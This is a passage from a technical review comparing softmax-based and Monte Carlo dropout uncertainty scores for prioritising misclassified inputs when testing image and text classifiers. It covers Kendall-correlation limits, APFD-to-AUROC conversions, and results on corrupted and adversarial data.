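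The factor in square brackets is largest at p = 0.5 and falls quickly as p approaches 0 or 1. For the same logit variance, an input at p = 0.5 has about 640 times the dropout variance of an input at p = 0.99. The approximation holds only for small changes in z, but the effect is visible in the table. The logit variance is 1.63 for the unstable input and 0.34 for the confident one, a ratio of about 5. Their dropout variances differ by a factor of 340, mostly because the confident input has a high average probability.

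If the logit varied equally for every input, dropout variance would rank two-class inputs in almost exactly the same order as MaxP. It can add information only if the logit varies more for some inputs than for others, and that helps a tester only if the inputs with more variable logits are also the ones the network gets wrong.

Ma and colleagues used dropout variance partly because modern networks have poorly calibrated probabilities. But overconfidence distorts the variance too. Tripling the raw scores in every run moves a probability of 0.9 to about 0.999 and cuts its variance by a factor of nearly 500. Dividing by MaxP does little to correct this. With two classes, MaxP lies between 0.5 and 1, so the division can at most double the score.

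The Gini score makes the link to the earlier scores exact. For any number of classes,

$$\text{Gini}(\bar{p}) = \text{average Gini of the single runs} + K \times \text{Var}$$

For the unstable input this is 0.48 = 0.344 + 2 × 0.068. Dropout variance is the part of the Gini score that comes from disagreement between runs. Mutual information is the corresponding part of entropy. A tester who uses dropout variance alone misses the uncertainty that the runs agree on.

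### Ambiguous inputs

In the table, the ambiguous input has the same dropout variance, votes and divergence as the confident input, and lower mutual information. But if the averaged probabilities are correct, the network is wrong on 47% of inputs like the ambiguous one and 3% of inputs like the confident one. MaxP ranks the ambiguous input first, while dropout variance ties it for last.

Such a case arises only when the runs agree very closely. The logit of the ambiguous input has a variance of only 0.003, about a hundredth of the confident input's. If its logit had varied as much as the confident input's, its dropout variance would have been about 0.02, a hundred times higher. Most inputs near a boundary probably get a high dropout variance, since the factor [p(1 − p)]² is largest there. The exceptions are inputs that resemble many training examples, such as the scrawled 4 that might be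 a 9, where the training data held many similar digits with both labels.

Repeated runs are most useful when the ordinary run is confident but the dropout runs disagree. Suppose the ordinary run gives an input a MaxP of 0.95, but the probability of the predicted class drops below one half in a third of the dropout runs. The input looks safe by MaxP, but both the variance and the votes flag it.

### Choosing the dropout rate and the number of runs

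The dropout rate largely determines how much the runs differ. Ma and colleagues explain that too high a rate damages the network enough to make its predictions poor, while too low a rate makes the runs nearly identical. In the journal version of their study, they chose 0.25 by experiment for a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used 0.35 for the other networks. Their earlier preprint used 0.2 for a similar ten-layer network.

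According to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), most applications set the dropout rate arbitrarily, often at 0.5, or search a grid of values. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched such a grid, found that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5%. The rate that gives the highest accuracy may not give the variance that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. A tester with some labelled inputs could choose the rate by how well the resulting variance ranks known faults, just as one can tune the softmax temperature to improve a ranking.

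More runs make the scores more precise. If the outputs roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate of their variance from $R$ runs has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(R-1)}$, which is 71% for 5 runs, 20% for 50 and 10% for 200. Ma and colleagues used 50 runs to balance precision against computation, and Weiss and Tonella used 200. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) recommends adding runs until the average and the variance stabilize.

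Scores based on votes also need many runs because a few runs can produce only a few distinct scores. With two classes and five runs, the vote can only split 5 to 0, 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so the variation ratio takes just three values. Fifty runs allow 26. Even then, an accurate network gives a unanimous vote on many inputs, and those inputs all tie. When choosing data for retraining, Ma and colleagues broke such ties by labelling the input with the lower MaxP first.

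Some networks are trained without dropout. The ten-layer network was one of these, and Ma and colleagues added dropout only when they ran the tests. The predictions still spread, but Gal and Ghahramani's argument does not apply, because it assumes that the weights were trained with dropout. The spread then measures how sensitive the prediction is to randomly dropping units, which the network was not trained to handle.

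### Is Monte Carlo dropout Bayesian?

Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training searches one family of distributions for the best match to the Bayesian posterior. Their result does not establish how good the best match is, and critics have argued that it can be poor.

One objection is that dropout's uncertainty estimate doesn't shrink as it should when data accumulate. For example, a model might have a single weight, which it outputs as its estimate of a length. The true length is 10 cm and each measurement has a standard error of 1 cm. Bayesian uncertainty falls to about 0.1 cm after 100 measurements and about 0.01 cm after 10,000. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the best value for the weight is the average measurement, about 10, and each run returns either that value or 0. The standard deviation of these outputs is about 5 cm after both 100 and 10,000 measurements.

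Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. If every training example is repeated several times, the spread under dropout stays the same, so the method gives the same uncertainty after one observation as after a thousand identical ones. They call the result somewhat contrived. It also assumes that weight decay stays fixed, while in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation weight decay should fall as the training set grows. This would change the weights, but the developer would still choose the dropout rate.

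In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall let training adjust the dropout rate along with the weights. They replaced each on-or-off draw with a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 0 or 1, so that the rate could change gradually. They reported better calibration, and performance comparable to that of the best fixed rate without having to search for it. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

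Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of dropout's distribution over weights. Dropout either keeps a weight at its trained value or sets it to zero. In a small regression model with ten weights, this allows 1,024 possible functions. None of them was the true one, so the method gave the truth a probability of zero. The distribution's many separate peaks also come from this construction, not from the data. They instead interpret dropout as a change to the model that gives each weight an on-off switch, set at random at a fixed rate that is not learned from the data. Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, gives a related interpretation, in which dropout approximates the posterior of a model whose weights are either exactly zero or spread over a wide range.

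Testers need a useful ranking of inputs rather than a full distribution, so a spread that fails to grow where data are scarce matters more to them than a zero probability for the exact truth. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) reports this failure in small networks fitted to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a fully Bayesian network both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread under dropout stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in the region without data, and its spread did not increase there.

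This conflicts with the Mauna Loa result, and both experiments are small regression problems, very different from image classification. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method. But a regression network's output is much like a classifier's raw score. If the spread of classifiers' raw scores also hardly differs between inputs, dropout variance will mostly reproduce the MaxP ranking.

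Dropout scores can also be justified without the Bayesian interpretation. Ma and colleagues' preprint calls the sub-networks mutants, a term from software testing, where engineers make small changes to a program to see which tests detect them. An input whose predicted class changes when a few neurons are dropped probably lies near a class boundary, whatever the sub-networks represent. The objections to the Bayesian interpretation matter much less under this justification, but it gives no theoretical reason to expect the scores to detect missing knowledge, so only experiments can show whether they find faults.

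### Deep ensembles

The usual alternative is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes training several networks separately, each from different random starting weights. The developer then runs every input through all of them. Each network replaces one dropout run, so the developer can calculate variance, votes and mutual information as before.

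Separately trained networks can be expected to disagree where data are scarce, because training pushes them all towards the same answers on the training examples but constrains them little elsewhere. Djupskås and colleagues saw this when they combined dropout networks that had started from different random weights. The spread of the combined predictions widened in the gap in the data, much as the Gaussian process's did, and the match was even closer when the networks were trained without dropout.

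The members of an ensemble can also agree on inputs unlike any in their training data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns by trial and error and has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never met. To prevent this, they add a different fixed random function to each member's output. Training makes the sums agree on the observed data, but the random functions make them differ elsewhere. They proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior.

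Fifty dropout runs need only one trained network, whereas an ensemble of five needs five. Training the others requires the training data and recipe, which a tester of someone else's network may not have. But an ensemble can expose errors that dropout misses, however many runs are made. If the network under test classifies a photograph as "cat" in every dropout run, and four separately trained networks all classify it as "dog", the photograph is a strong candidate for labelling. If all five networks learned the same mistake from the same data, they will agree on the wrong label and the ensemble will miss the error.

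## How well do the scores find misclassified inputs?

When the pool comes from the same source as the training data, ranking by MaxP finds faults far earlier than random order, and dropout scores rarely do better than MaxP. Most of the evidence comes from six studies: four from 2019 to 2022, and two from autumn 2026 that add larger networks and more varied data.

### The experiments

Ma and colleagues trained five image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving eight network-dataset pairs with accuracies of 89.3% to 99.6%. For each pair, they scored all 10,000 test images and calculated the Kendall correlation between each score and misclassification. Byun and colleagues trained digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST in the same format. They ranked the digits by softmax entropy, by entropy averaged over 10 or 100 dropout runs, and by surprise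 adequacy, which measures how far an input's internal activations lie from those seen in training. The rankings had APFDs of 88% to 94.8%, compared with just above 50% or more for a random order.

Feng and colleagues tested the Gini score on two networks for each of four image datasets. They compared it only with coverage and surprise methods, so their results do not show whether it beats MaxP or entropy. To find out, Weiss and Tonella repeated the study and added MaxP, margin, entropy and a dropout score (the variation ratio over 200 runs). They wrote their own code without consulting the original and replaced one image dataset with IMDB film reviews. They also trained every network 100 times, because random variation between training runs can change how well a method appears to work.

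In one of the two 2026 studies, Li and colleagues compared 23 existing methods with a new one of their own on six trained networks from public sources, including a vision transformer and two versions of BERT. They ran each experiment five times on the same trained networks, so the repeats do not show how much the results depend on training. They did not test a dropout score. The other study, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested one on 14 pairs of network and dataset with accuracies from 55% to 99%.

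### Results on one scale

Weiss and Tonella and Li and colleagues report raw APFD. Liu and colleagues use the version that Byun and colleagues introduced, which divides by the result of a perfect order. Both can be converted to AUROC, the share of fault-and-correct pairs in the right order. If a share p of the pool are faults, then

$$APFD = \frac{p}{2} + (1-p) \times AUROC$$

In the ten-input pool with faults ranked 1st and 4th, p is 0.2 and AUROC is 14/16, so APFD is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.80, as before. Dividing APFD by its maximum, 1 − p/2, gives almost the same figure that Liu and colleagues report.

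The table applies these formulas to the published results. It shows the more accurate of Liu and colleagues' two networks on each dataset. A random order would score 50% in every row.

| Data | Study | Accuracy | MaxP | Dropout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Weiss and Tonella | 99.2% | 99% | 98% |
| MNIST | Liu and colleagues | 99.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weiss and Tonella | 90.2% | 90% | 87% |
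| Fashion-MNIST | Li and colleagues | 92.5% | 86% | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Liu and colleagues | 90.2% | 89% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weiss and Tonella | 69.2% | 80% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 80.3% | 84% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | 95.5% | 94% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Liu and colleagues | 78.9% | 87% | 44% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Li and colleagues | 95.4% | 91% | – |
| ImageNet-100 (100 kinds of object) | Li and colleagues | 88.8% | 92% | – |
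| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | Liu and colleagues | 58.1% | 83% | 58% |
| IMDB | Weiss and Tonella | 83.7% | 78% | 62% |
| IMDB | Liu and colleagues | 80.3% | 76% | 65% |
| AGNews (news in 4 topics) | Li and colleagues | 93.5% | 88% | – |
| AGNews | Liu and colleagues | 91.5% | 86% | 69% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of Wikipedia article) | Li and colleagues | 99.0% | 91% | – |

The studies' results are close where they overlap. For MNIST, MaxP gets 98.6% in Weiss and Tonella's study and 98.5% in Liu and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues' rescaled APFD, which equals AUROC, was 98.4% for the Gini score. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported similar figures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB in 2016.

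Converting APFD to AUROC changes how some results compare. In Li and colleagues' study, MaxP's raw APFD was 77.1% on CIFAR-10, 83.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 85.1% on AGNews, 86.9% on ImageNet-100, 88.7% on SVHN and 90.7% on DBPedia. ImageNet-100 ranks third, but its classifier makes more errors than those for SVHN and DBPedia, which lowers the maximum possible APFD. It ranks first on AUROC, so MaxP works at least as well for a vision transformer with 100 classes as for a small digit classifier.

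MaxP tends to rank faults better when the network is more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rises from 80% for a network with 69% accuracy to 94% for one with 96% accuracy. Liu and colleagues' other CIFAR-10 network, with 89% accuracy, falls in between at 90%. IMDB and AGNews show the same pattern, but Fashion-MNIST does not. The networks differ in more than accuracy, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, CIFAR-10 results from networks with 70% or 80% accuracy probably understate how well MaxP would work on a good modern classifier.

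As a share of the pool, the average position of a fault in the ranking is about 1 − APFD. DBPedia has 70,000 test articles, of which the classifier gets about 680 wrong. The average fault would be at position 35,000 in a random order, about 6,500 under MaxP, and 340 in a perfect order. For Weiss and Tonella's MNIST networks, the average fault is at position 178 of 10,000 under MaxP and 265 under dropout. The average probably makes the ranking look worse than a tester would find it, because a few confident errors far down the list raise it a great deal.

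### Choosing among the softmax scores

MaxP, margin, entropy and the Gini score give almost the same results on ordinary data. Weiss and Tonella found differences of at most 0.42 percentage points of APFD between them on any dataset, and no statistically significant difference over 100 trained networks. Li and colleagues' results are similar:

| Data | MaxP | Margin | Entropy | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
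| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| SVHN | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| AGNews | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| DBPedia | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.7 |

The largest gap is 0.8 points, between margin and entropy on ImageNet-100, which has the most classes.

The choice of score can matter more when the budget is small. Liu and colleagues also measured how early faults appear among the first 500 inputs, with 1 for a perfect order. On one Tiny ImageNet network, entropy reached 0.90 and margin 0.82. On the other, margin reached 0.91 and entropy 0.89. No score was consistently ahead, so a tester has little reason to prefer any of them to MaxP, the simplest.

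### Dropout scores

In Weiss and Tonella's study, the variation ratio had a lower APFD than MaxP on all three datasets for which they report both: 97.4% against 98.2% on MNIST, 83.7% against 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, and 60.4% against 73.5% on IMDB. A likely reason for the large gap on IMDB is that all reviews with a unanimous vote get the same variation ratio, even when their MaxP differs.

Liu and colleagues found that MaxP scored higher than dropout on 13 of their 14 pairs. The exception was a transformer on AGNews, where dropout led by 0.830 to 0.828 on their scale. On three pairs, two on CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny ImageNet, dropout did worse than a random order. The paper does not report the dropout rate or the number of runs, which makes these failures hard to explain. Two of the three were on ResNet-type networks, which usually train without dropout, and a rate too high for such a network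 would ruin its predictions. The result is therefore better evidence that dropout scores are easy to get wrong than that they cannot work on large networks.

Neither study tested dropout variance itself, but Ma and colleagues did. MaxP correlated more strongly with misclassification than variance did on all eight pairs. For VGG10, the ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correlations were 0.365 for MaxP and 0.282 for variance. Dividing the variance by MaxP raised its correlation on every pair, but never above MaxP's. The score based on votes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, beat MaxP on five pairs. This would be the best argument for dropout on ordinary data, but the advantage may come from how the Kendall correlation treats ties.

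### How to read the Kendall correlations

A correlation of 0.365 sounds moderate, and Ma and colleagues describe it that way. They conclude that no score can perfectly separate faults from correctly classified inputs. But even a perfect ranking would not reach 1 here. The exact limit, which Ma and colleagues do not calculate, follows from the definition of tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{U_s \times U_f}}$$

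$U_f$ is the number of pairs with one misclassified and one correctly classified input. The score puts C of these pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order. $U_s$ is the number of pairs of inputs with different scores.

1. In a pool of N inputs with a share p of faults, $U_f$ is p(1 − p)N².
2. If no two inputs have the same score, $U_s$ is the number of all pairs, about N²/2.
3. A perfect score puts every pair in the right order, so C − D equals $U_f$.
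4. The highest possible correlation is therefore $\sqrt{U_f/U_s} = \sqrt{2p(1-p)}$.

For VGG10, which gets 8% of the test images wrong, the limit is 0.38. MaxP's 0.365 is 95% of the way there.

Ties raise the limit, because they reduce $U_s$. If a share t of the pool all have the same score, and no other inputs tie, the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{1-t^2}}$$

With 8% errors, the highest possible tau-b rises from 0.38 with no ties to 0.64 when 80% of the inputs are tied. The ten-input pool with faults ranked 1st and 4th shows why this rise is misleading. With ten different scores, tau-b is 12/√(45 × 16) = 0.45. If the six inputs at the bottom, all correctly classified, get the same score, 15 pairs become ties and tau-b rises to 12/√(30 × 16) = 0.55. A tester who follows the ranking still finds both faults after the same number of labels.

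The table compares Ma and colleagues' correlations with the limit for a score without ties. MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers, and WLeNet is a LeNet with more filters.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Limit without ties | MaxP | Dropout variance | Vote divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 98.51% | 0.171 | 0.280 | 0.163 | 0.356 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.05% | 0.137 | 0.208 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
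| WLeNet, MNIST | 99.57% | 0.093 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.277 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.322 | 0.411 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 89.99% | 0.424 | 0.337 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 92.88% | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.290 | 0.416 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 91.99% | 0.384 | 0.365 | 0.282 | 0.340 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.77% | 0.409 | 0.339 | 0.334 | 0.437 |

The vote divergence exceeds the limit on four pairs, so many inputs must have tied. For WLeNet on MNIST, even a perfect ranking could reach 0.277 only if at least 94% of the digits had the same score. That is plausible, since 50 dropout runs of a network this accurate will vote unanimously on most digits. The divergence's higher result on this network, 0.277 against 0.099 for MaxP, is therefore little evidence that it finds more faults. Ties do not raise APFD in this way, and on that measure Weiss and Tonella's variation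 ratio, the score most similar to the divergence, did worse than MaxP.

MaxP exceeds the limit on all three MNIST networks, so some of its values must also be tied. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 once the top raw score leads the others by about 17, which can easily happen with clear digits. Ties may also have inflated MaxP's lead over variance.

For a score without ties, the correlation equals the limit multiplied by (2 × AUROC − 1), so it can be converted to AUROC. If some inputs tie, the conversion overstates AUROC. On Fashion-MNIST, it gives 90%, 90% and 93% for MaxP on the three networks, and 87%, 83% and 90% for variance. The MaxP figures are close to those in the other studies, so ties probably had little effect there, and a lead of three to seven points for MaxP is believable. For VGG10, the conversion gives 97.5% for MaxP and 87% for variance. The MaxP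 figure is suspiciously high, given that MaxP got 94% on Liu and colleagues' more accurate CIFAR-10 network, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### Newer methods

Since 2022 researchers have proposed many methods that use more than the output probabilities. Some compare an input with its neighbours, some disturb the input or the network and watch whether the prediction changes, and some train a separate model to rank the inputs. Li and colleagues tested eight of them, and on ordinary data none beat MaxP on more than one dataset. Four never did. The wins of the other four were mostly small:

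- PRIMA, which creates altered copies of both inputs and networks, had an APFD of 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST, against 83.7% for MaxP.
- CertPri, which measures how easily a deliberate disturbance changes the prediction, had 88.9% on SVHN, against 88.7%.
- NNS, which also takes account of how uncertain the network is about similar inputs, had 87.0% on ImageNet-100, against 86.9%.
- DATIS, which checks whether nearby training examples support the prediction, had 95.7% on DBPedia, against 90.7%.

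Across the study's 18 settings, which include corrupted and adversarial data, the four softmax scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7, where 1 is best. The eight newer methods had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7. PRIMA, the best of the eight, ran on only nine settings.

Li and colleagues' method, DuFP, beat all four softmax scores on all six ordinary datasets, by 0.4 points on ImageNet-100 to 4.8 points on DBPedia. DuFP uses activations in the network's last hidden layer to find the training examples closest to each new input. It then calculates two scores. One compares how well these neighbours support the predicted class and the strongest competing class, and the other measures how far the input lies from the training examples of the predicted class. DuFP ranks inputs by a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.2 on distance for most datasets. Using either score alone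 usually gave worse results than an intermediate weight.

Liu and colleagues' own method, NCIP, also came first in their study. It measures how much the class probabilities of 30 copies of the network, saved at different points in training, differ from those of the finished network, then adds the margin. On their scale, NCIP averaged 0.909 over the 14 pairs, against 0.883 for MaxP. The largest gain was on an IMDB transformer, from 0.725 to 0.844.

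Researchers tend to test their own methods under favourable conditions, and neither team tested the other's. Results for older methods also vary between studies. NNS beat MaxP on eight of Liu and colleagues' 14 pairs, by at most 0.012, but on only one of Li and colleagues' six datasets. MaxP needs only the output probabilities, while DuFP also needs the training data and NCIP needs the saved copies, which someone testing another person's network may not have.

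### What the extra computing buys

The softmax scores take almost no time to compute once the network has run on the pool. Li and colleagues measured 0.01 to 0.07 seconds for each dataset, even for DBPedia's 70,000 articles. DuFP took from 11 seconds to 19 minutes, and PRIMA took from 32 to 71 minutes on the three datasets where it ran.

Dropout multiplies the time spent running the network by the number of runs. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, ranking an MNIST test set took 1 second with MaxP and 221 seconds with 200 dropout runs, including the time to run the network. Fashion-MNIST took 2 and 392 seconds, and IMDB took 3 and 364. In Liu and colleagues' study, dropout took 6.4 seconds against 5.5 for a tiny network on MNIST, but 39 times as long for the 152-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, where it took twelve and a half minutes.

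For a fixed pool, six minutes of computing is little compared with the work of an expert labeling hundreds of inputs, so dropout would be worth running if it found even a few more faults. On ordinary data, though, it usually finds fewer. Computing time matters more when a deployed system collects inputs continuously, since 200 runs for every input would multiply the computing needed by about 200.

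Extra runs are more likely to pay in the following cases:

- The network's own labelled test set shows a gain. Before labelling new data, a developer can rank the existing test set by MaxP and by dropout and see which one puts the known errors earlier. This works as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones.
- The pool differs from the training data. On corrupted MNIST digits, for instance, Weiss and Tonella found dropout ahead of MaxP.
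- The developer has saved copies of the network. Liu and colleagues' method ran 30 of them in about half the time that dropout took on the 152-layer ResNet, plus two and a half minutes of one-time preparation, and it ranked the faults much better. Disagreement between versions of a network can be informative even where dropout's version of it is not.

A single test set may be too small to settle a close comparison between MaxP and dropout. If a digit classifier makes 85 errors on 10,000 images, an AUROC near 98.6% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, as large as the gap between MaxP and dropout in Weiss and Tonella's MNIST results. Scoring the same errors with both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences of this size only become clear over many trained networks.

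## When do the scores miss errors?

Ranking test inputs by uncertainty misses errors with a high MaxP, because they land at the bottom of the list, where nobody labels them. It also wastes labels on correct predictions with a low MaxP. Both happen on ordinary data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ranked 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a classifier that gets 861 of them wrong. The 1,000 images with the lowest MaxP included about 460 errors, so labelling them would use about 540 labels on correct predictions and miss about 400 errors. A perfect ranking would use only 139 labels on correct predictions and miss no errors.

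### How the two cases arise

Even with a perfectly calibrated network, choosing the most uncertain inputs can miss errors and use labels on correct predictions. Suppose the network gives 9,000 inputs a MaxP (highest softmax probability) of 0.99 and another 1,000 a MaxP of 0.70. About 90 of the confident predictions and 300 of the uncertain ones are wrong. A tester who labels the 1,000 uncertain inputs finds the 300 errors but misses the other 90, and 700 of the labels go to correct predictions. With two classes, MaxP cannot fall below 0.50, so on average at least half the labels go to correct predictions, even if the tester picks only the most uncertain inputs.

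Overconfidence adds to the problem only if it raises the MaxP of some errors above that of many correct predictions. This can happen with inputs far from the training data, as in the cat and dog example, but also with ordinary ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, attribute some confident errors to noisy features, where a feature is the output of one neuron or filter in a hidden layer. In a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, they switched off one feature at a time and recorded how much each prediction's confidence fell. Switching off some features had almost no effect on confident correct predictions but a large effect on confident errors.

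### A deliberate stress test

Hu and colleagues measured how much damage the two kinds of input can do. They tested 11 selection methods: eight for finding errors, two for estimating accuracy, and random choice. They used two networks for each of five image datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic signs.

A genetic algorithm made the troublesome inputs. It starts from a real image, creates 200 slightly altered versions by changing contrast, brightness, blur and noise, keeps the version closest to the goal, and repeats for up to 200 rounds. The goal was either an uncertain but correct image or a confident error. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, an uncertain but correct image had to have a MaxP of at most 0.50 and a margin of at most 0.01. A confident error had to have a MaxP above 0.95. These images were then added to the test set up to the labelling budget, which was 10%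 of the test set.

The table gives test-relative coverage, averaged over the ten networks. The last column gives the share of the added confident errors that each method found. Adaptive test selection (ATS) favours inputs whose output probabilities differ from those of the inputs already chosen. The table omits two methods for which the study reports conflicting scores on the original data.

| Method | Original data | Uncertain correct images added | Confident errors added | Added errors found |
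|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 9% |
| MaxP | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Gini score | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Dropout votes | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1% |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 9% |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7% |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1% |

The uncertain but correct images made MaxP perform worse than random choice. This was almost inevitable, because the algorithm built these images to have a low MaxP and made enough of them to fill the whole budget. PRIMA did better, and Hu and colleagues suggest this is because it alters each image many times and checks whether the prediction changes. These images may keep the same prediction even though they are close to a decision boundary.

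The score fell from 0.70 to 0.45 because MaxP missed the added errors. On most of the networks, it still found about as many of the original errors as before. For example, one MNIST network makes 113 errors on the original test images, and MaxP found about 107 of them with 1,000 labels, for a coverage of 0.95. After the researchers added 1,000 confident errors, the pool held 1,113 errors, of which 1,000 labels could find at most 1,000. Finding the same 107 then gave a coverage of only 0.11. The score did not change on the two CIFAR-100 networks, which already made more errors than the budget could cover.

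These figures show how badly a ranking can fail in extreme cases, since real pools rarely contain so many inputs of either kind. Hu and colleagues advise developers of new methods to test them on both kinds of input and to combine the output probabilities with features of the input. They also found that retraining on the selected images often lowered accuracy when the pool contained uncertain but correctly classified images. The methods for estimating accuracy depend on the outputs of a hidden layer, and with the wrong layer they did worse than random selection.

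### Corrupted inputs

Distribution shift can produce both kinds of input without anyone designing them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, MaxP's APFD fell from 83.7% on clean Fashion-MNIST images to 54.8% on corrupted ones, barely better than a random order. On ImageNet-100, it fell only from 86.9% to 86.1%.

Corruption causes more errors, and that alone lowers APFD, whose maximum is 1 − p/2 when a share p of predictions are wrong. Li and colleagues don't report error rates on corrupted data, but their results help bound those rates. On the corrupted clothing images, RTS, a method that filters out noisy inputs, reached an APFD of 58.9%, so at most 82% of the predictions were wrong. If corruption did not reduce the number of errors, at least 7.5% were wrong, as on clean images. Putting these two error rates into the formula that links APFD to AUROC gives a range of possible AUROCs for MaxP.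 The table gives the ranges for the other datasets.

| Data | APFD, clean | APFD, corrupted | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 54.8% | 86% | 55–77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 70.0% | 84% | 75–95% |
| SVHN | 88.7% | 87.8% | 91% | 90–97% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9% | 86.1% | 92% | 91–99% |
| AGNews | 85.1% | 73.2% | 88% | 75–97% |
| DBPedia | 90.7% | 80.7% | 91% | 81–98% |

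The ranking is certainly worse on corrupted data only for Fashion-MNIST. For SVHN and ImageNet-100 it is about as good as before or better. The other three ranges include the clean value, so the extra errors alone may explain the fall in APFD. The ImageNet-100 classifier also performed well on the corrupted data. Its accuracy must have stayed above 73%, since another method reached an APFD of 86.6%.

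The clothing images may be a special case. Weiss and Tonella, who created the corrupted set, used flips and rotations as well as noise and blur, because nearly all the original clothes face the same way. A blurred shoe still looks somewhat like the shoes in the training data, but an upside-down shoe may look more like another class. If so, the network can misclassify it with high confidence.

Weiss and Tonella found a smaller fall in MaxP's APFD on Fashion-MNIST, from 86.4% to 72.3%. Their pools mix corrupted images with clean ones, which probably makes the task easier, because the model classifies many of the clean images correctly with a high MaxP. APFD also fell from 98.2% to 88.1% on MNIST, from 70.8% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.5% to 68.9% on IMDB.

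Dropout is also most likely to help on corrupted data, because it is meant to detect inputs about which the network has learned too little, but the gains are small. In the same study, dropout votes beat MaxP by 90.6% to 88.1% on corrupted MNIST and by 73.1% to 72.3% on corrupted Fashion-MNIST, but lost by 56.6% to 68.9% on corrupted IMDB. Chen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 50 dropout runs and ranked the inputs by the Gini score of the average. On corrupted data, this beat MaxP for six of eight networks, but never by more than about half a percentage point.

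### Adversarial inputs

Two studies seem to contradict each other on adversarial images. Ma and colleagues found that adding them to the test set raised the correlation between MaxP and misclassification from 0.10–0.36 on real images alone to 0.64–0.78, and concluded that adversarial data are not a hard test for selection methods. Li and colleagues found that MaxP's APFD fell to 51.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.3% on SVHN when half the pool was adversarial.

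Part of the increase in correlation comes from the larger share of errors, which raises the highest correlation a score can reach. For the CIFAR-10 network VGG10, Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.703 to 0.706 on four mixed sets, each with 10,000 real images and 10,000 adversarial ones. The network gets 801 of the real images and all of the adversarial ones wrong, so 54% of each set are errors. A score without ties can then reach a correlation of at most 0.705, compared with 0.38 on the real images alone. MaxP's correlation nearly doubled, but as a share of the limit it rose only from 95% to 100%.

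Still, the ranking did improve. For the LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, MaxP rose from 79% of the limit on real images to between 92% and 95% on the same four kinds of mixed set, which corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 90% to 96–97%. Adversarial images in that study were easier to find than natural errors.

The low APFDs, by contrast, come from poor ordering, not from the limit. The same calculation as for corrupted data gives MaxP an AUROC between 47% and 55% on all three image datasets, whatever the error rate, so its order was about as good as a random one.

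#### When the attack stops

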